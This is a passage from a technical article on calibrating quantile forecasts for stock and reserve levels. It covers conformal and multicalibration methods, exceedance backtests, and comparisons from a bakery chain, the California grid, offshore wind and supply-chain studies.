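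For data with more inputs, they add a ridge penalty. Many combinations of penalty and level give the right leave-one-out coverage, so they choose the one whose exceedances are least correlated with the inputs. Increasing only the penalty, with the level fixed at τ, can also restore coverage, but in their simulations this shrank the coefficients too much and gave less accurate estimates than tuning both.

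#### An additive adjustment

Another of their methods resembles conformalized quantile regression but uses no calibration set. It fixes the intercept at a constant c, fits the slopes around it, and chooses the c whose leave-one-out coverage is closest to τ. Since the slopes can adapt to c, raising c can tilt the surface instead of just shifting it up.

Without a penalty, this method also fails when there are too many inputs for the number of cases. With three or more inputs for every ten cases, it almost always chose the highest constant allowed, and coverage was still too low. Raising that limit did not help. With a ridge penalty, coverage was accurate for every number of inputs tested.

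#### A fixed dual threshold

The remaining method builds on an earlier paper by the same authors, *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). That paper's method adds the new case to the training data with a guessed outcome and refits the model, so the model adapts to the new case as much as to the training cases. The forecast is the highest guess that the refitted model still covers.

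This guarantees coverage of at least τ, but with many inputs the forecasts are much too high. The earlier paper corrects them using the new case's dual variable, which rises from −(1 − τ) to τ as the guess increases. It draws a random threshold between those limits and forecasts the highest guess whose dual variable is at or below that threshold. Coverage is then exactly τ on average.

In a simulation with 40 inputs and 200 cases, the average forecast varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the randomly drawn threshold, and the exceedance rate ranged from half to more than twice the target. Few managers would accept a stock level that depends so heavily on a random number. Gibbs and colleagues therefore replace the random threshold with a fixed one, the τth quantile of the dual variables from the original fit. This removes the randomness, but each new forecast still requires extra computation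 that grows at least with the cube of the number of inputs. The level and additive methods produce new forecasts as quickly as ordinary linear regression.

#### Results on crime and news data

Gibbs and colleagues tested all these methods on the crime data, with up to 99 inputs, and on the news data, with up to 55. They repeated each test on 20 random splits and again used two-sided 90% intervals. For conformalized quantile regression, they used a quarter of the training data for calibration.

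| Method | Coverage | Interval length | Link between misses and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected quantile regression | Too low, and worse with more inputs | – | Strong |
| Conformalized quantile regression | On target | Longer than the level and additive methods | Strong |
| Adjusted level, with penalty | On target | Among the shortest | Weaker |
| Additive adjustment, with penalty | On target | Among the shortest | Weaker |
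| Fixed dual threshold | On target | Longer than the level and additive methods | Among the weakest |
| Random dual threshold | On target | Longest, up to twice the adjusted level's | Among the weakest |

The right-hand column gives the largest correlation-like measure between any input and the misses. If an input marks a group, a large value for that input means that coverage in the group is wrong. The level and additive methods did worse on this measure than the dual thresholds because their penalty biases the slopes, but they did much better than a single constant added after fitting.

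The adjusted level is therefore a good starting point for a forecaster who needs an overall exceedance rate from a linear model with many inputs. The dual shortcut doesn't apply to boosted trees, but their users can still choose the training level by ordinary cross-validation, which requires refitting, or use a calibration set.

### Getting the rate right for each kind of case

None of these corrections guarantees the target rate for every value of the inputs. There are proofs that no useful method can do so without assumptions about the data.

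Suppose temperature is a continuous input and the shop wants a guarantee at exactly 21.37 degrees. Suppose also that only one day in a million falls within a narrow band around that temperature, and that demand on those days always exceeds some huge number M. A record of 1,000 days has a 99.9% chance of containing no such day, in which case it looks the same as a record from an ordinary shop, where nothing unusual happens at 21.37 degrees. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every temperature, for every possible distribution, must therefore forecast at least M there almost 90% of the time, even for the ordinary shop. Because M can be any number, the forecast has to be infinite that often.

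A maximum exceedance rate can be guaranteed for every sufficiently large group, but the overall rate must then be much lower than that maximum. If the overall rate is 0.5%, no group with at least 5% of the days can have a rate above 10%, because its exceedances alone would make up more than 0.5% of all days. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better than this crude approach.

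The problem is easier if the outcome's density has an upper limit. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) makes this assumption, so an error in the forecast can cause only a limited error in coverage. On the shop's quiet days, the density is never above 0.04 per unit, so a forecast that is one unit off changes the exceedance rate by at most 4 percentage points. Accurate quantile forecasts are then close to conditionally calibrated, and the calibration step only has to make a small overall correction.

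#### Separate corrections for groups

If the forecaster can name the groups that matter, the easiest remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The rank argument applies within each group, as long as the forecaster defines the groups without using the calibration outcomes. For the fitted model that forecasts 108 and 250, the shop would add about 4.8 units on quiet days and 26.9 on busy days, which gives the right rate on both.

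Each group then needs its own calibration cases. With 99 quiet and 99 busy days, the exceedance rate for each kind of day has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With fifty groups of four cases each, the method could not produce a finite forecast at τ = 0.9.

*LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) uses the fitted model to define the groups. It trains gradient-boosted trees on squared error and puts two cases in the same group if they land in the same leaf in each of the first k trees. A larger k gives more and smaller groups. Each group gets its own margin from the calibration residuals.

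They compared this with a single margin on eleven benchmark data sets. Their method improved coverage in the worst-covered region on all eleven and had a significantly better interval score on eight. The interval score penalizes both wide intervals and misses. The method did not consistently beat others that adapt the margin to the inputs. As in a standard quantile regression forest, the groups may also fail to reflect an input that changes only the spread.

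#### Multicalibration

Groups often overlap. A shop might want the right rate on Saturdays, during promotions and in each of its regions, and a Saturday promotion belongs to several of these groups at once. Multicalibration requires a forecast to be approximately right for a whole collection of such groups. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, define it for a quantile forecast q(X) by the condition

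|E[h(X, q(X)) × (1(Y ≤ q(X)) − τ)]| < ε for every h in a chosen collection.

Here 1(Y ≤ q(X)) is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and ε is a tolerance. If h is 1 for Saturdays and 0 for other days, the expression is the share of Saturdays times their coverage error. The collection can also include groups defined by the forecast, such as all cases with a forecast between 200 and 300.

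Group size matters when choosing ε, because a tolerance of 0.01 allows a coverage error of 2 percentage points in a group with half of the cases but 20 points in a group with 5% of them.

The algorithm repeats two steps until no violation exceeds the tolerance:

1. It searches for the group in which coverage is furthest from τ, weighted by the group's size.
2. It lowers the forecasts in that group if coverage is too high, or raises them if coverage is too low.

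Suppose the shop starts with its constant forecast of 250.5. Coverage is 10 percentage points too high on quiet days and 10 too low on busy ones. If the algorithm moves each forecast by 1 unit per percentage point of error, it lowers the quiet-day forecast by 10 units and raises the busy-day forecast by 10. Repeating this moves both forecasts towards the correct percentiles.

Boosting with the quantile loss searches for the same violations as it grows each tree. Multicalibration searches for them after the model is fitted, on separate data and in groups the forecaster has chosen. This extra step can be useful even for an accurate model. In Ye and Li's simulation of mean forecasts, a random forest often had a lower squared error than a linear model but larger errors in the averages for some subgroups.

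Too many rounds bring back the original problem, because the algorithm starts to fit chance variation in the calibration data. Ye and Li describe a trade-off between calibration and overall loss, and recommend stopping early based on violations in a separate validation set. The forecaster therefore needs enough data for fitting, correcting and checking.

#### Weighting the loss by density

A different approach changes the loss itself. Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, start from the effect of a small forecast error e at some input x. If f(x) is the outcome's density at the true quantile, then

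- the coverage error is about f(x)e, so its square is f(x)²e², and
- the expected quantile loss rises by about ½f(x)e².

The quantile loss therefore gives too little weight to cases with a high density if the aim is to keep squared coverage errors small. Multiplying each case's loss by f(x) corrects this.

For the shop, the density at the 90th percentile is six times as high on quiet days as on busy days. A two-unit error therefore changes the exceedance rate by about 3.5 percentage points on a quiet day and 0.6 on a busy day. The squared coverage error is 36 times as large on the quiet day, but the increase in quantile loss is only six times as large.

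Chen and Li estimate the density from the gap between two forecasts at levels just above and below τ, because a narrow gap means outcomes are dense there. They use the weights to refine the quantile model, then apply the usual conformal correction using another part of the data. They report much better conditional coverage on high-dimensional real data sets.

Weighting the loss by density makes the exceedance rate more even, but a shop that chose τ from its costs should keep the unweighted loss, which already measures those costs.

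### Data that drift

Exchangeability fails if demand or the mix of cases changes after calibration. A forecaster who knows how the mix will change can reweight the calibration cases. For a holiday season with 80% busy days instead of 50%, the shop would give each busy day in the calibration set a weight of 1.6 and each quiet day a weight of 0.4. A shop that multiplies its mean forecast by a constant could then find the right holiday multiplier, about 1.345, before the season starts.

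Often nobody knows the change in advance. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for this case in 2021. The forecaster no longer fixes the level used in the calibration step at τ. Instead, they start with a level a₁ = τ and update it after every outcome:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(eₜ − (1 − τ)).

Here eₜ is 1 if the outcome exceeded the forecast and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small positive step size. With τ = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the level rises by 0.009 after an exceedance and falls by 0.001 after any other day.

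The long-run rate is guaranteed even if the data change in an arbitrary way. Adding up the updates over T days gives

average exceedance rate − (1 − τ) = (aₜ₊₁ − a₁)/(γT), with t = T.

The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is above 1, the method gives an infinite forecast, which no outcome exceeds, so the level falls. When it is below 0, every outcome exceeds the forecast, so the level rises. Because the level is bounded, the difference between the average exceedance rate and the target shrinks as T grows. If the level starts at 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the average rate over 250 days can be at most 1.2 percentage points above the target. With γ = 0.01, the limit is 4.4 points.

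A larger step size also makes the level adapt faster. Suppose the holiday season begins without warning, and the level at which the shop sets its multiplier has to rise from 0.90 to about 0.937. With γ = 0.01, covering 63% of that distance takes about 65 days on average, by which time the season may be over. With γ = 0.05, it takes about 13 days, but the level jumps by 0.045 after every stockout, and three stockouts in a row push it above 1. A level above 1 would require infinite stock, so the shop has to cap its orders, and the guarantee no longer holds when demand exceeds the cap.

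The guarantee also covers only the average exceedance rate over time, so the forecaster still needs a good underlying model and separate checks for different kinds of day.

When stockouts hide demand, the update has an advantage for retailers over a calibration set. Calculating the residuals in a calibration set requires the actual demand, but the update requires only knowing whether demand exceeded the stock, and selling out early in the day is good evidence that it did.

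## Mean-based and quantile-trained forecasts tested side by side

After a correction from held-out data, a mean forecast with a margin and a quantile model can both meet a 10% exceedance target overall, so their exceedance rates alone don't show which is better. A fair comparison uses the same inputs and past data for both methods and adds a sensible margin to the mean forecast, since the mean itself is not meant to be exceeded 10% of the time. It then scores both methods on later cases by exceedance rate and by average quantile loss, or actual costs if known.

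### Testing the exceedance record

Two tests from banking are in common use. The economist Paul Kupiec proposed the simpler one in 1995, for checking whether a number of exceedances is compatible with the target. If outcomes exceed the forecast in x of n cases and the target rate is p = 1 − τ, the statistic is

LR = 2[x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))].

The likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, measures how much more likely the record is at the observed rate than at the target rate. If the forecast is accurate and the cases are independent, LR is above 3.84 in about 5% of samples. A forecaster who accepts that risk of a false alarm rejects the forecast when LR is above 3.84.

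Suppose demand exceeds the shop's stock on 35 of 250 days, with a target of 10%. The expected count is 25, and

LR = 2[35 ln(35/25) + 215 ln(215/225)] = 2(11.776 − 9.774) = 4.00.

That is just enough to reject the forecast. With 34 exceedances, LR would be 3.27, and the shop would accept any count from 17 to 34. If the true rate were 14%, the shop would reject the forecast only about half the time with a year of data.

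The 3.84 cut-off is less reliable at high quantile levels. With 250 cases and a 1% target, a record without any exceedances gives LR = 5.03, which is above the cut-off, although an accurate forecast produces such a record in 8% of years. Exact binomial probabilities are safer in such cases.

Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test looks for clustering. It sorts each pair of consecutive days by whether demand exceeded the forecast (1) or not (0), so n₀₁ is the number of times an exceedance followed a day without one. Let

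- π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁), the exceedance rate after a day without an exceedance,
- π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁), the rate after a day with one, and
- π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁)/(n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁), the rate over all pairs.

The statistic is

LR = 2[n₀₀ ln((1 − π₀)/(1 − π)) + n₀₁ ln(π₀/π) + n₁₀ ln((1 − π₁)/(1 − π)) + n₁₁ ln(π₁/π)],

and the cut-off is again 3.84. Suppose the shop has exactly 25 exceedances in 250 days, so that Kupiec's statistic is zero, but eight of them came the day after another. If the first and last days had no exceedance, the counts are n₀₀ = 207, n₀₁ = n₁₀ = 17 and n₁₁ = 8. The rate is 7.6% after an ordinary day and 32% after an exceedance, and LR is 10.6. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the rate and the clustering, with a cut-off of 5.99.

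Neither test uses the inputs. In the running example, stocking 1.258 times the mean leaves the shop short far more often on busy days than on quiet ones, but the overall exceedance rate is 10%. If quiet and busy days come in random order, yesterday's result doesn't help predict today's, and this forecast passes both tests as often as the correct one. If each day has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the day before, the rate after an exceedance rises to about 17%, which Christoffersen's test can detect given enough data.

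Running Kupiec's test on busy days alone is a more direct check. With 125 busy days, the multiplier produces about 24 exceedances, which gives LR = 9.5.

### Comparing the quantile loss

A forecaster may not know which groups to check. The quantile loss helps because it also depends on how well the forecast follows the inputs. These are the shop's expected losses at τ = 0.9:

| Forecast | Quiet days | Busy days | All days | Exceedance rate |
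|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional 90th percentiles | 1.76 | 10.53 | 6.14 | 10% |
| 1.258 × mean | 2.60 | 11.64 | 7.12 | 10% |

The multiplier's loss is 16% higher, although the exceedance rates are equal. If a missing unit costs $9 and a surplus unit costs $1, the average daily cost is ten times the loss, which is $71.20 for the multiplier and $61.40 for the quantile-trained forecast.

Losses are noisy too. The natural test subtracts one forecast's daily loss from the other's and divides the average difference by its standard error. For these two forecasts, the standard error over 250 independent days is about 0.38, so a true difference of 0.98 would give a statistically significant result in roughly 70% of years. Dependence between days would make the standard error larger.

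A shop with a fixed target still needs the exceedance count as well, because a low loss does not guarantee the right rate.

### Daily orders at a bakery chain

The most direct field comparison comes from a large German bakery chain. In *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods*, Huber (2019) forecast daily demand for six kinds of bun and five kinds of bread in five stores. He trained the models on up to 63 weeks of data and tested them on the following 25, which gave 55 orders a day over 150 test days. When a product sold out, he estimated the missing demand from the usual pattern of sales over the day.

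He compared three ways to reach each level:

- a mean forecast plus a margin from the normal formula,
- a mean forecast plus the required percentile of past forecast errors, and
- a model trained directly on the quantile loss.

Huber combined each with a linear model, with LightGBM's boosted trees and with an ensemble of 50 neural networks. The versions in the table learned from all products and stores together and had inputs such as the weather and the calendar. Huber set the costs of a missing unit and a surplus unit to sum to 1, so his average cost equals the average quantile loss. For each level, the table gives the extra cost relative to the cheapest method, followed by the exceedance rate.

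| Model | Method | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean + normal margin | 5.9% / 47% | 4.9% / 9% | 4.0% / 5% |
| Linear | Mean + percentile of errors | 5.4% / 49% | 5.2% / 9% | 4.9% / 5% |
| Linear | Quantile loss | 5.1% / 48% | 10.0% / 10% | 12.8% / 5% |
| LightGBM | Mean + normal margin | 0.6% / 47% | 0.4% / 13% | 2.1% / 8% |
| LightGBM | Mean + percentile of errors | 0.9% / 49% | 0.2% / 12% | 1.7% / 8% |
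| LightGBM | Quantile loss | 1.6% / 48% | 6.4% / 10% | 11.4% / 6% |
| Neural networks | Mean + normal margin | 0.7% / 48% | 0.0% / 10% | 0.0% / 5% |
| Neural networks | Mean + percentile of errors | 0.3% / 49% | 0.4% / 10% | 1.5% / 5% |
| Neural networks | Quantile loss | 0.0% / 50% | 6.8% / 9% | 11.2% / 5% |

At τ = 0.5, the methods cost about the same. At τ = 0.8 and above, both kinds of margin cost less than quantile training for all three models, and by 0.95 the difference was 8 to 11 percentage points.

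The quantile models had a higher loss even though, with LightGBM, they came closer to the target exceedance rate. At τ = 0.95, demand exceeded the quantile forecasts on 6% of occasions and the mean-based ones on 8%. Since the overall rate was about right, the higher loss means that the orders were too high on some days and too low on others. A high percentile takes more data to estimate than a mean, and a quantile model has to learn from sparse tail cases how that percentile varies with every input. The margin methods learn the effect of the inputs from the whole distribution and use the tail only to set the margin. Huber suspects that more thorough tuning for each level and a different scaling of the inputs might have helped the quantile models.

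The normal margin did well even though demand often wasn't normally distributed. In a test on the errors of two standard time-series methods, only about a quarter of the series were compatible with a normal distribution. For the neural networks at τ = 0.95, costs were still 1.5 points lower with the normal margin than with the percentile of past errors, which depends on a few extreme days.

Better mean forecasts mattered more than the choice of margin. Across methods, the median rank correlation between cost and the RMSE of the mean forecast was 0.94, compared with only 0.42 between cost and distance from the target service level. Huber measured RMSE before adding the margins, so the result doesn't justify ranking final stock levels by RMSE, but it does suggest that a shop with a poor mean forecast should improve that first. *A data-driven newsvendor problem* (2019), the journal article based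 on this work, also concludes that better forecasting outweighs the other benefits of data-driven methods.

Even exponential smoothing, which forecasts each product's sales from a weighted average of its past sales, did better than the quantile-trained LightGBM model at τ = 0.95. With a normal margin, it cost 5.7% more than the best method, while the LightGBM model cost 11.4% more despite its extra inputs.

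Quantile training did better in one setting, where Huber fitted a separate linear model to each product in each store. At τ = 0.9, the quantile version cost 11.8% more than the best method, while the mean forecast with a percentile of past errors cost 20.7% more than the best method. Supply disruptions and partial shop closures can cause days of very low demand. Squared error is more sensitive to such unusual days, which may have distorted these small linear models.

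The results also depended on the amount of training data. At τ = 0.7 with six weeks of data, the quantile-trained neural networks led to costs 18.7% higher than the best method trained on the full data, compared with 36.3% for the mean networks with a percentile margin. With the full 63 weeks, the margin method was slightly ahead, at 0.3% against 0.9%. This pattern is contrary to what the theory of tail estimates would suggest, but 0.7 is a moderate level, and Huber did not publish the same comparison at 0.95.

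### Nurse staffing

Ban and Rudin argued for choosing the order directly from the data in a single step, instead of first estimating the demand distribution. One of their methods is equivalent to quantile regression with many inputs. Another, the kernel method, weights each past day by how similar its inputs are to today's and chooses the order that would have minimized the weighted cost over those days. With newsvendor costs, that order is a weighted quantile of past demand.

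They tested their methods on nurse staffing in the UK, where a hospital short of regular nurses has to call in agency nurses, who cost much more per hour. Ban told Amazon Science that the kernel method, their best one-step algorithm, beat the benchmark from practice by 24%, a statistically significant difference.

This result supports quantile training in a narrower sense than is often assumed, because the kernel method does not fit a quantile model by minimizing the loss over coefficients. According to Huber, the same study found that forecasting first and optimizing afterwards outperformed the linear one-step method on only about a year of data.

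Results from a single hospital or bakery may not carry over to other data. *A meta analysis of data-driven newsvendor approaches* found that studies in this field are typically hard to reproduce because researchers test new methods on small proprietary data sets, share neither data nor code, and use different benchmarks. The choice of benchmark matters a lot because a quantile model can look impressive compared with a constant stock level but mediocre compared with a good mean forecast plus a margin.

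### Reserves for the California grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's electricity grid, holds reserves for errors in its forecast of net load (demand minus wind and solar generation). Until February 2023, it set the upward reserve at the 97.5th percentile of past forecast errors for the same hour, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends. Adding that percentile to the forecast is a fixed-margin method, with one margin for each hour and type of day.

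On February 1, 2023 it replaced this with quantile regression. Market participants had asked for a method that used weather forecasts as well as history (Motley, 2024, *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*). This makes sense because a cloudy day with uncertain solar output should need a larger reserve than a clear one.

The new method first uses quantile regressions to predict extreme errors in load, solar and wind separately, each from its own forecast and the square of that forecast. The operator then combines these predictions into a single input, called the mosaic variable, and another quantile regression uses it to predict the extreme error in net load. Every regression uses data from the past 180 days, split by hour and type of day.

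CAISO's own market monitor, the Department of Market Monitoring, was not persuaded. Its *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (2023) compared the two methods on market data from February to September 2023, using 180 days of history for both. The table gives the results for the upward reserve in the 15-minute market. The last row is an estimate derived from the other rows.

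| | All hours, regression / past errors | 4 to 9 p.m., regression / past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Average reserve (MW) | 1,367 / 1,510 | 1,765 / 1,801 |
| Average distance from outcome to limit (MW) | 1,337 / 1,464 | 1,604 / 1,632 |
| Average shortfall when exceeded (MW) | 320 / 310 | 424 / 375 |
| Estimated quantile loss at τ = 0.975 (MW) | 46 / 45 | 60 / 55 |

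The monitor compares coverage with a 95% goal that applies to the upward and downward limits together. For each limit, 2.5% of errors should fall beyond it, so the upward rates of about 4% and 3% were both somewhat too high.

Quantile regression needed 9% less reserve over all hours, but that reserve was exceeded more often. The quantile loss accounts for both effects. It is 0.025 times the average distance plus 0.95 times the average shortfall, both taken over all intervals, with the shortfall counted as zero in intervals that had none. Over all hours, the two methods' losses are equal to within the rounding of the published coverage. In the evening, when solar output drops and reserves are most valuable, the old method's loss was lower by about 5 MW, a difference too large for rounding alone to reverse.

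The weather forecasts helped so little apparently because they were only weakly related to extreme errors. The monitor found that only 35% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from zero. The samples were also small for such a high percentile. Of about 514 observations for a weekday hour and 205 for a weekend hour, only about 13 and 5 lay beyond the target. Without the operator's caps, the fitted reserves ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. The monitor also reported that the operator had chosen the model using incorrectly constructed data. The monitor recommended that CAISO consider going back to percentiles of past errors until it had a better model.

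CAISO (2023) judged the operator's own trials more favorably, reporting comparable coverage with a lower average requirement over broad periods for a related reserve in the day-ahead market. But on the days when supply was tightest, the coverage of the two methods differed widely, and the operator was concerned about coverage in extreme heat. A regression on squared forecasts is weakest on such days, because their load forecasts can fall outside the range of the past 180 days.

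CAISO has nevertheless kept the method. The *2026 Q1 WEIM Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Report* (2026) from CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring still describes it as the way to calculate uncertainty, and CAISO has extended it to new day-ahead reserves. When CAISO (2025) tried other ways of selecting the historical sample for those reserves, coverage in several areas fell below the 97.5% target.

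### Offshore wind

Wind power suits quantile methods better because its distribution changes shape with the weather. In *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) forecast the next day's hourly output of all nine Belgian offshore wind farms. They trained their models on data from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on data from 2024, with five weather forecasts as inputs.

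They compared quantile-trained boosted trees, with a conformal correction, against three other methods. NGBoost and a Gaussian process both assume a normal distribution, and NGBoost uses boosted trees to predict its mean and standard deviation. Treeffuser uses boosted trees to generate random samples from the predicted distribution. The table gives the CRPS, which averages the quantile loss over quantile levels, as a percentage of each farm's capacity. "Low wind" means speeds too low for the turbines to start, and "high wind" means speeds at which they should run at full power.

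| Method | All hours | Low wind | Medium wind | High wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 6.3% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| NGBoost (mean and spread) | 6.0% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| Quantile-trained trees, corrected | 5.7% | 0.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Treeffuser | 5.6% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

Quantile training reduced the error by 5% overall compared with NGBoost and halved it in low wind. Wind power output cannot fall below zero or rise above capacity, so near either limit almost all the uncertainty is on one side. NGBoost's normal distribution is symmetric, so its intervals on calm days included negative power. Both models that assumed a normal distribution were also less well calibrated than the quantile-trained model in every wind range, although low wind was the hardest range for every method.

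These results are evidence against the normal formula more than against mean forecasts in general. Bruninx and colleagues did not test a mean forecast with a margin based on the actual errors in each wind range, which could have been as lopsided as the data. They also corrected only the quantile model on held-out data. Since the CRPS averages over levels from the 5th to the 95th percentile, it doesn't show how the methods compare at any single level.

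### Safety stocks before and after calibration

In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods with and without a correction, which helps separate the effect of training from that of calibration. They simulated a supply chain with three stages, such as a shop, a regional warehouse and a central warehouse.

Their coverage targets are nested. The first, 90.91%, is the probability that demand stays within the stock level of the stage nearest the customer. The second, 86.36%, is the probability that it stays within the limits of the first two stages together, and the third, 81.82%, covers all three. Only the first corresponds to an ordinary exceedance target, 9.1%. Coverage of 82% for all three stages is therefore on target, even though it is nine points below the first target.

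One experiment compared linear quantile regression and quantile-trained boosted trees with a conventional safety stock, which adds a margin based on the normal distribution to a linear mean forecast and models the spread separately. Each method had 1,000 training cases. The corrected versions used another 1,000 for calibration, and the results are averages over 50 repetitions.

| Method | First-stage exceedance rate, before / after | Coverage of all three stages, before / after | Average cost, before / after |
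|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9.1% | 81.8% | – |
| Mean + safety stock | 10.9% / 8.6% | 78.5% / 82.7% | 69.17 / 68.92 |
| Linear quantile regression | 9.3% / 8.6% | 81.3% / 82.6% | 70.39 / 70.53 |
| Quantile-trained boosted trees | 10.2% / 8.6% | 80.1% / 82.5% | 70.27 / 70.46 |

Before calibration, the quantile models were closer to the targets. The safety stock was the furthest off because its formula assumes normally distributed demand, and the actual demand was skewed. After calibration, all three met the targets, and the safety stock cost about 2% less than the other two.

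The simulated demand probably explains this. Its mean was an exponential function of the inputs, and its standard deviation was proportional to the mean. The safety stock's spread model works on a logarithmic scale, so it could fit that pattern closely, and calibration then corrected the size of the margin. A linear quantile model cannot represent an exponential curve, and boosted trees have to approximate it in steps from 1,000 cases. The ranking could easily have been different if the shape of the demand distribution had varied with the inputs.

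Part of the improvement in coverage could have come from the extra data, so in a related experiment Yang and colleagues fitted the uncorrected safety stock to all 2,000 cases. It cost 68.91, about the same as the corrected version's 68.98, but its coverage over all three stages was still only 79.0%.

#### Bike rentals

Yang and colleagues also applied the two quantile models to hourly bike rentals, treating them as demand in a hypothetical three-stage system. They trained the models on data up to January 6, 2012, calibrated them on the most recent 1,000 four-hour periods between that date and July, and tested them on July to December of that year.

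Before calibration, demand exceeded the first-stage forecast 33% of the time for linear quantile regression and 38% for boosted trees, against a target of 9.1%. After calibration, the rates were 8.7% and 9.9%, and average costs fell by 17% and 22%.

The large shortfall appeared only when the models forecast a later period, so overfitting was not the main cause. When Yang and colleagues split the same data at random, the uncorrected models covered all three stages together 84% and 86% of the time, slightly above the 82% target. The calibration data helped because they were more recent, and a mean forecast would have needed a margin set from recent data for the same reason. Yang and colleagues did not include a mean forecast in this test, so it does not show which kind of training works better when conditions change.

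### Competitions and pretrained models

Forecasting competitions offer many more entries but a less controlled comparison. In one track of the 2020 M5 competition, entrants forecast nine quantiles of Walmart's sales and were scored with a scaled quantile loss. Gradient-boosted trees did very well. But the entries differed in their inputs, tuning and methods of combining models as well as in their training loss, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of training loss.

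Since then, pretrained models have become a common alternative to training a model for each retailer. Their developers train them once on a large collection of time series, and users supply their own recent history and get forecasts without fitting the model. Amazon's Chronos-2, for example, was trained on the quantile loss and returns a range of quantiles.

A pretrained model cannot have overfitted the shop's sales if they were not in its training data, which removes one cause of excess exceedances. This may be why the pretrained networks in Zhao and colleagues' tests were much better calibrated than XGBoost. But the model learned its quantiles from other data, so its exceedance rate is not guaranteed to match the shop's target.

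In the Rossmann example, Chronos-2 made errors linked to promotions and Saturdays that did not show up in its overall results at central quantile levels. Even good results near the median are weak evidence of accuracy at the 95th or 99th percentile, where a stock target is likely to be.

A pretrained model makes correction easier because the shop needs no data for fitting. The shop can forecast each past day using only the data available at the time, then use all these forecasts for calibration. With 250 days of data, this gives it four times as many calibration cases as setting aside a quarter of the days would. It would still have to calibrate promotion days separately to correct the kind of error found at Rossmann.
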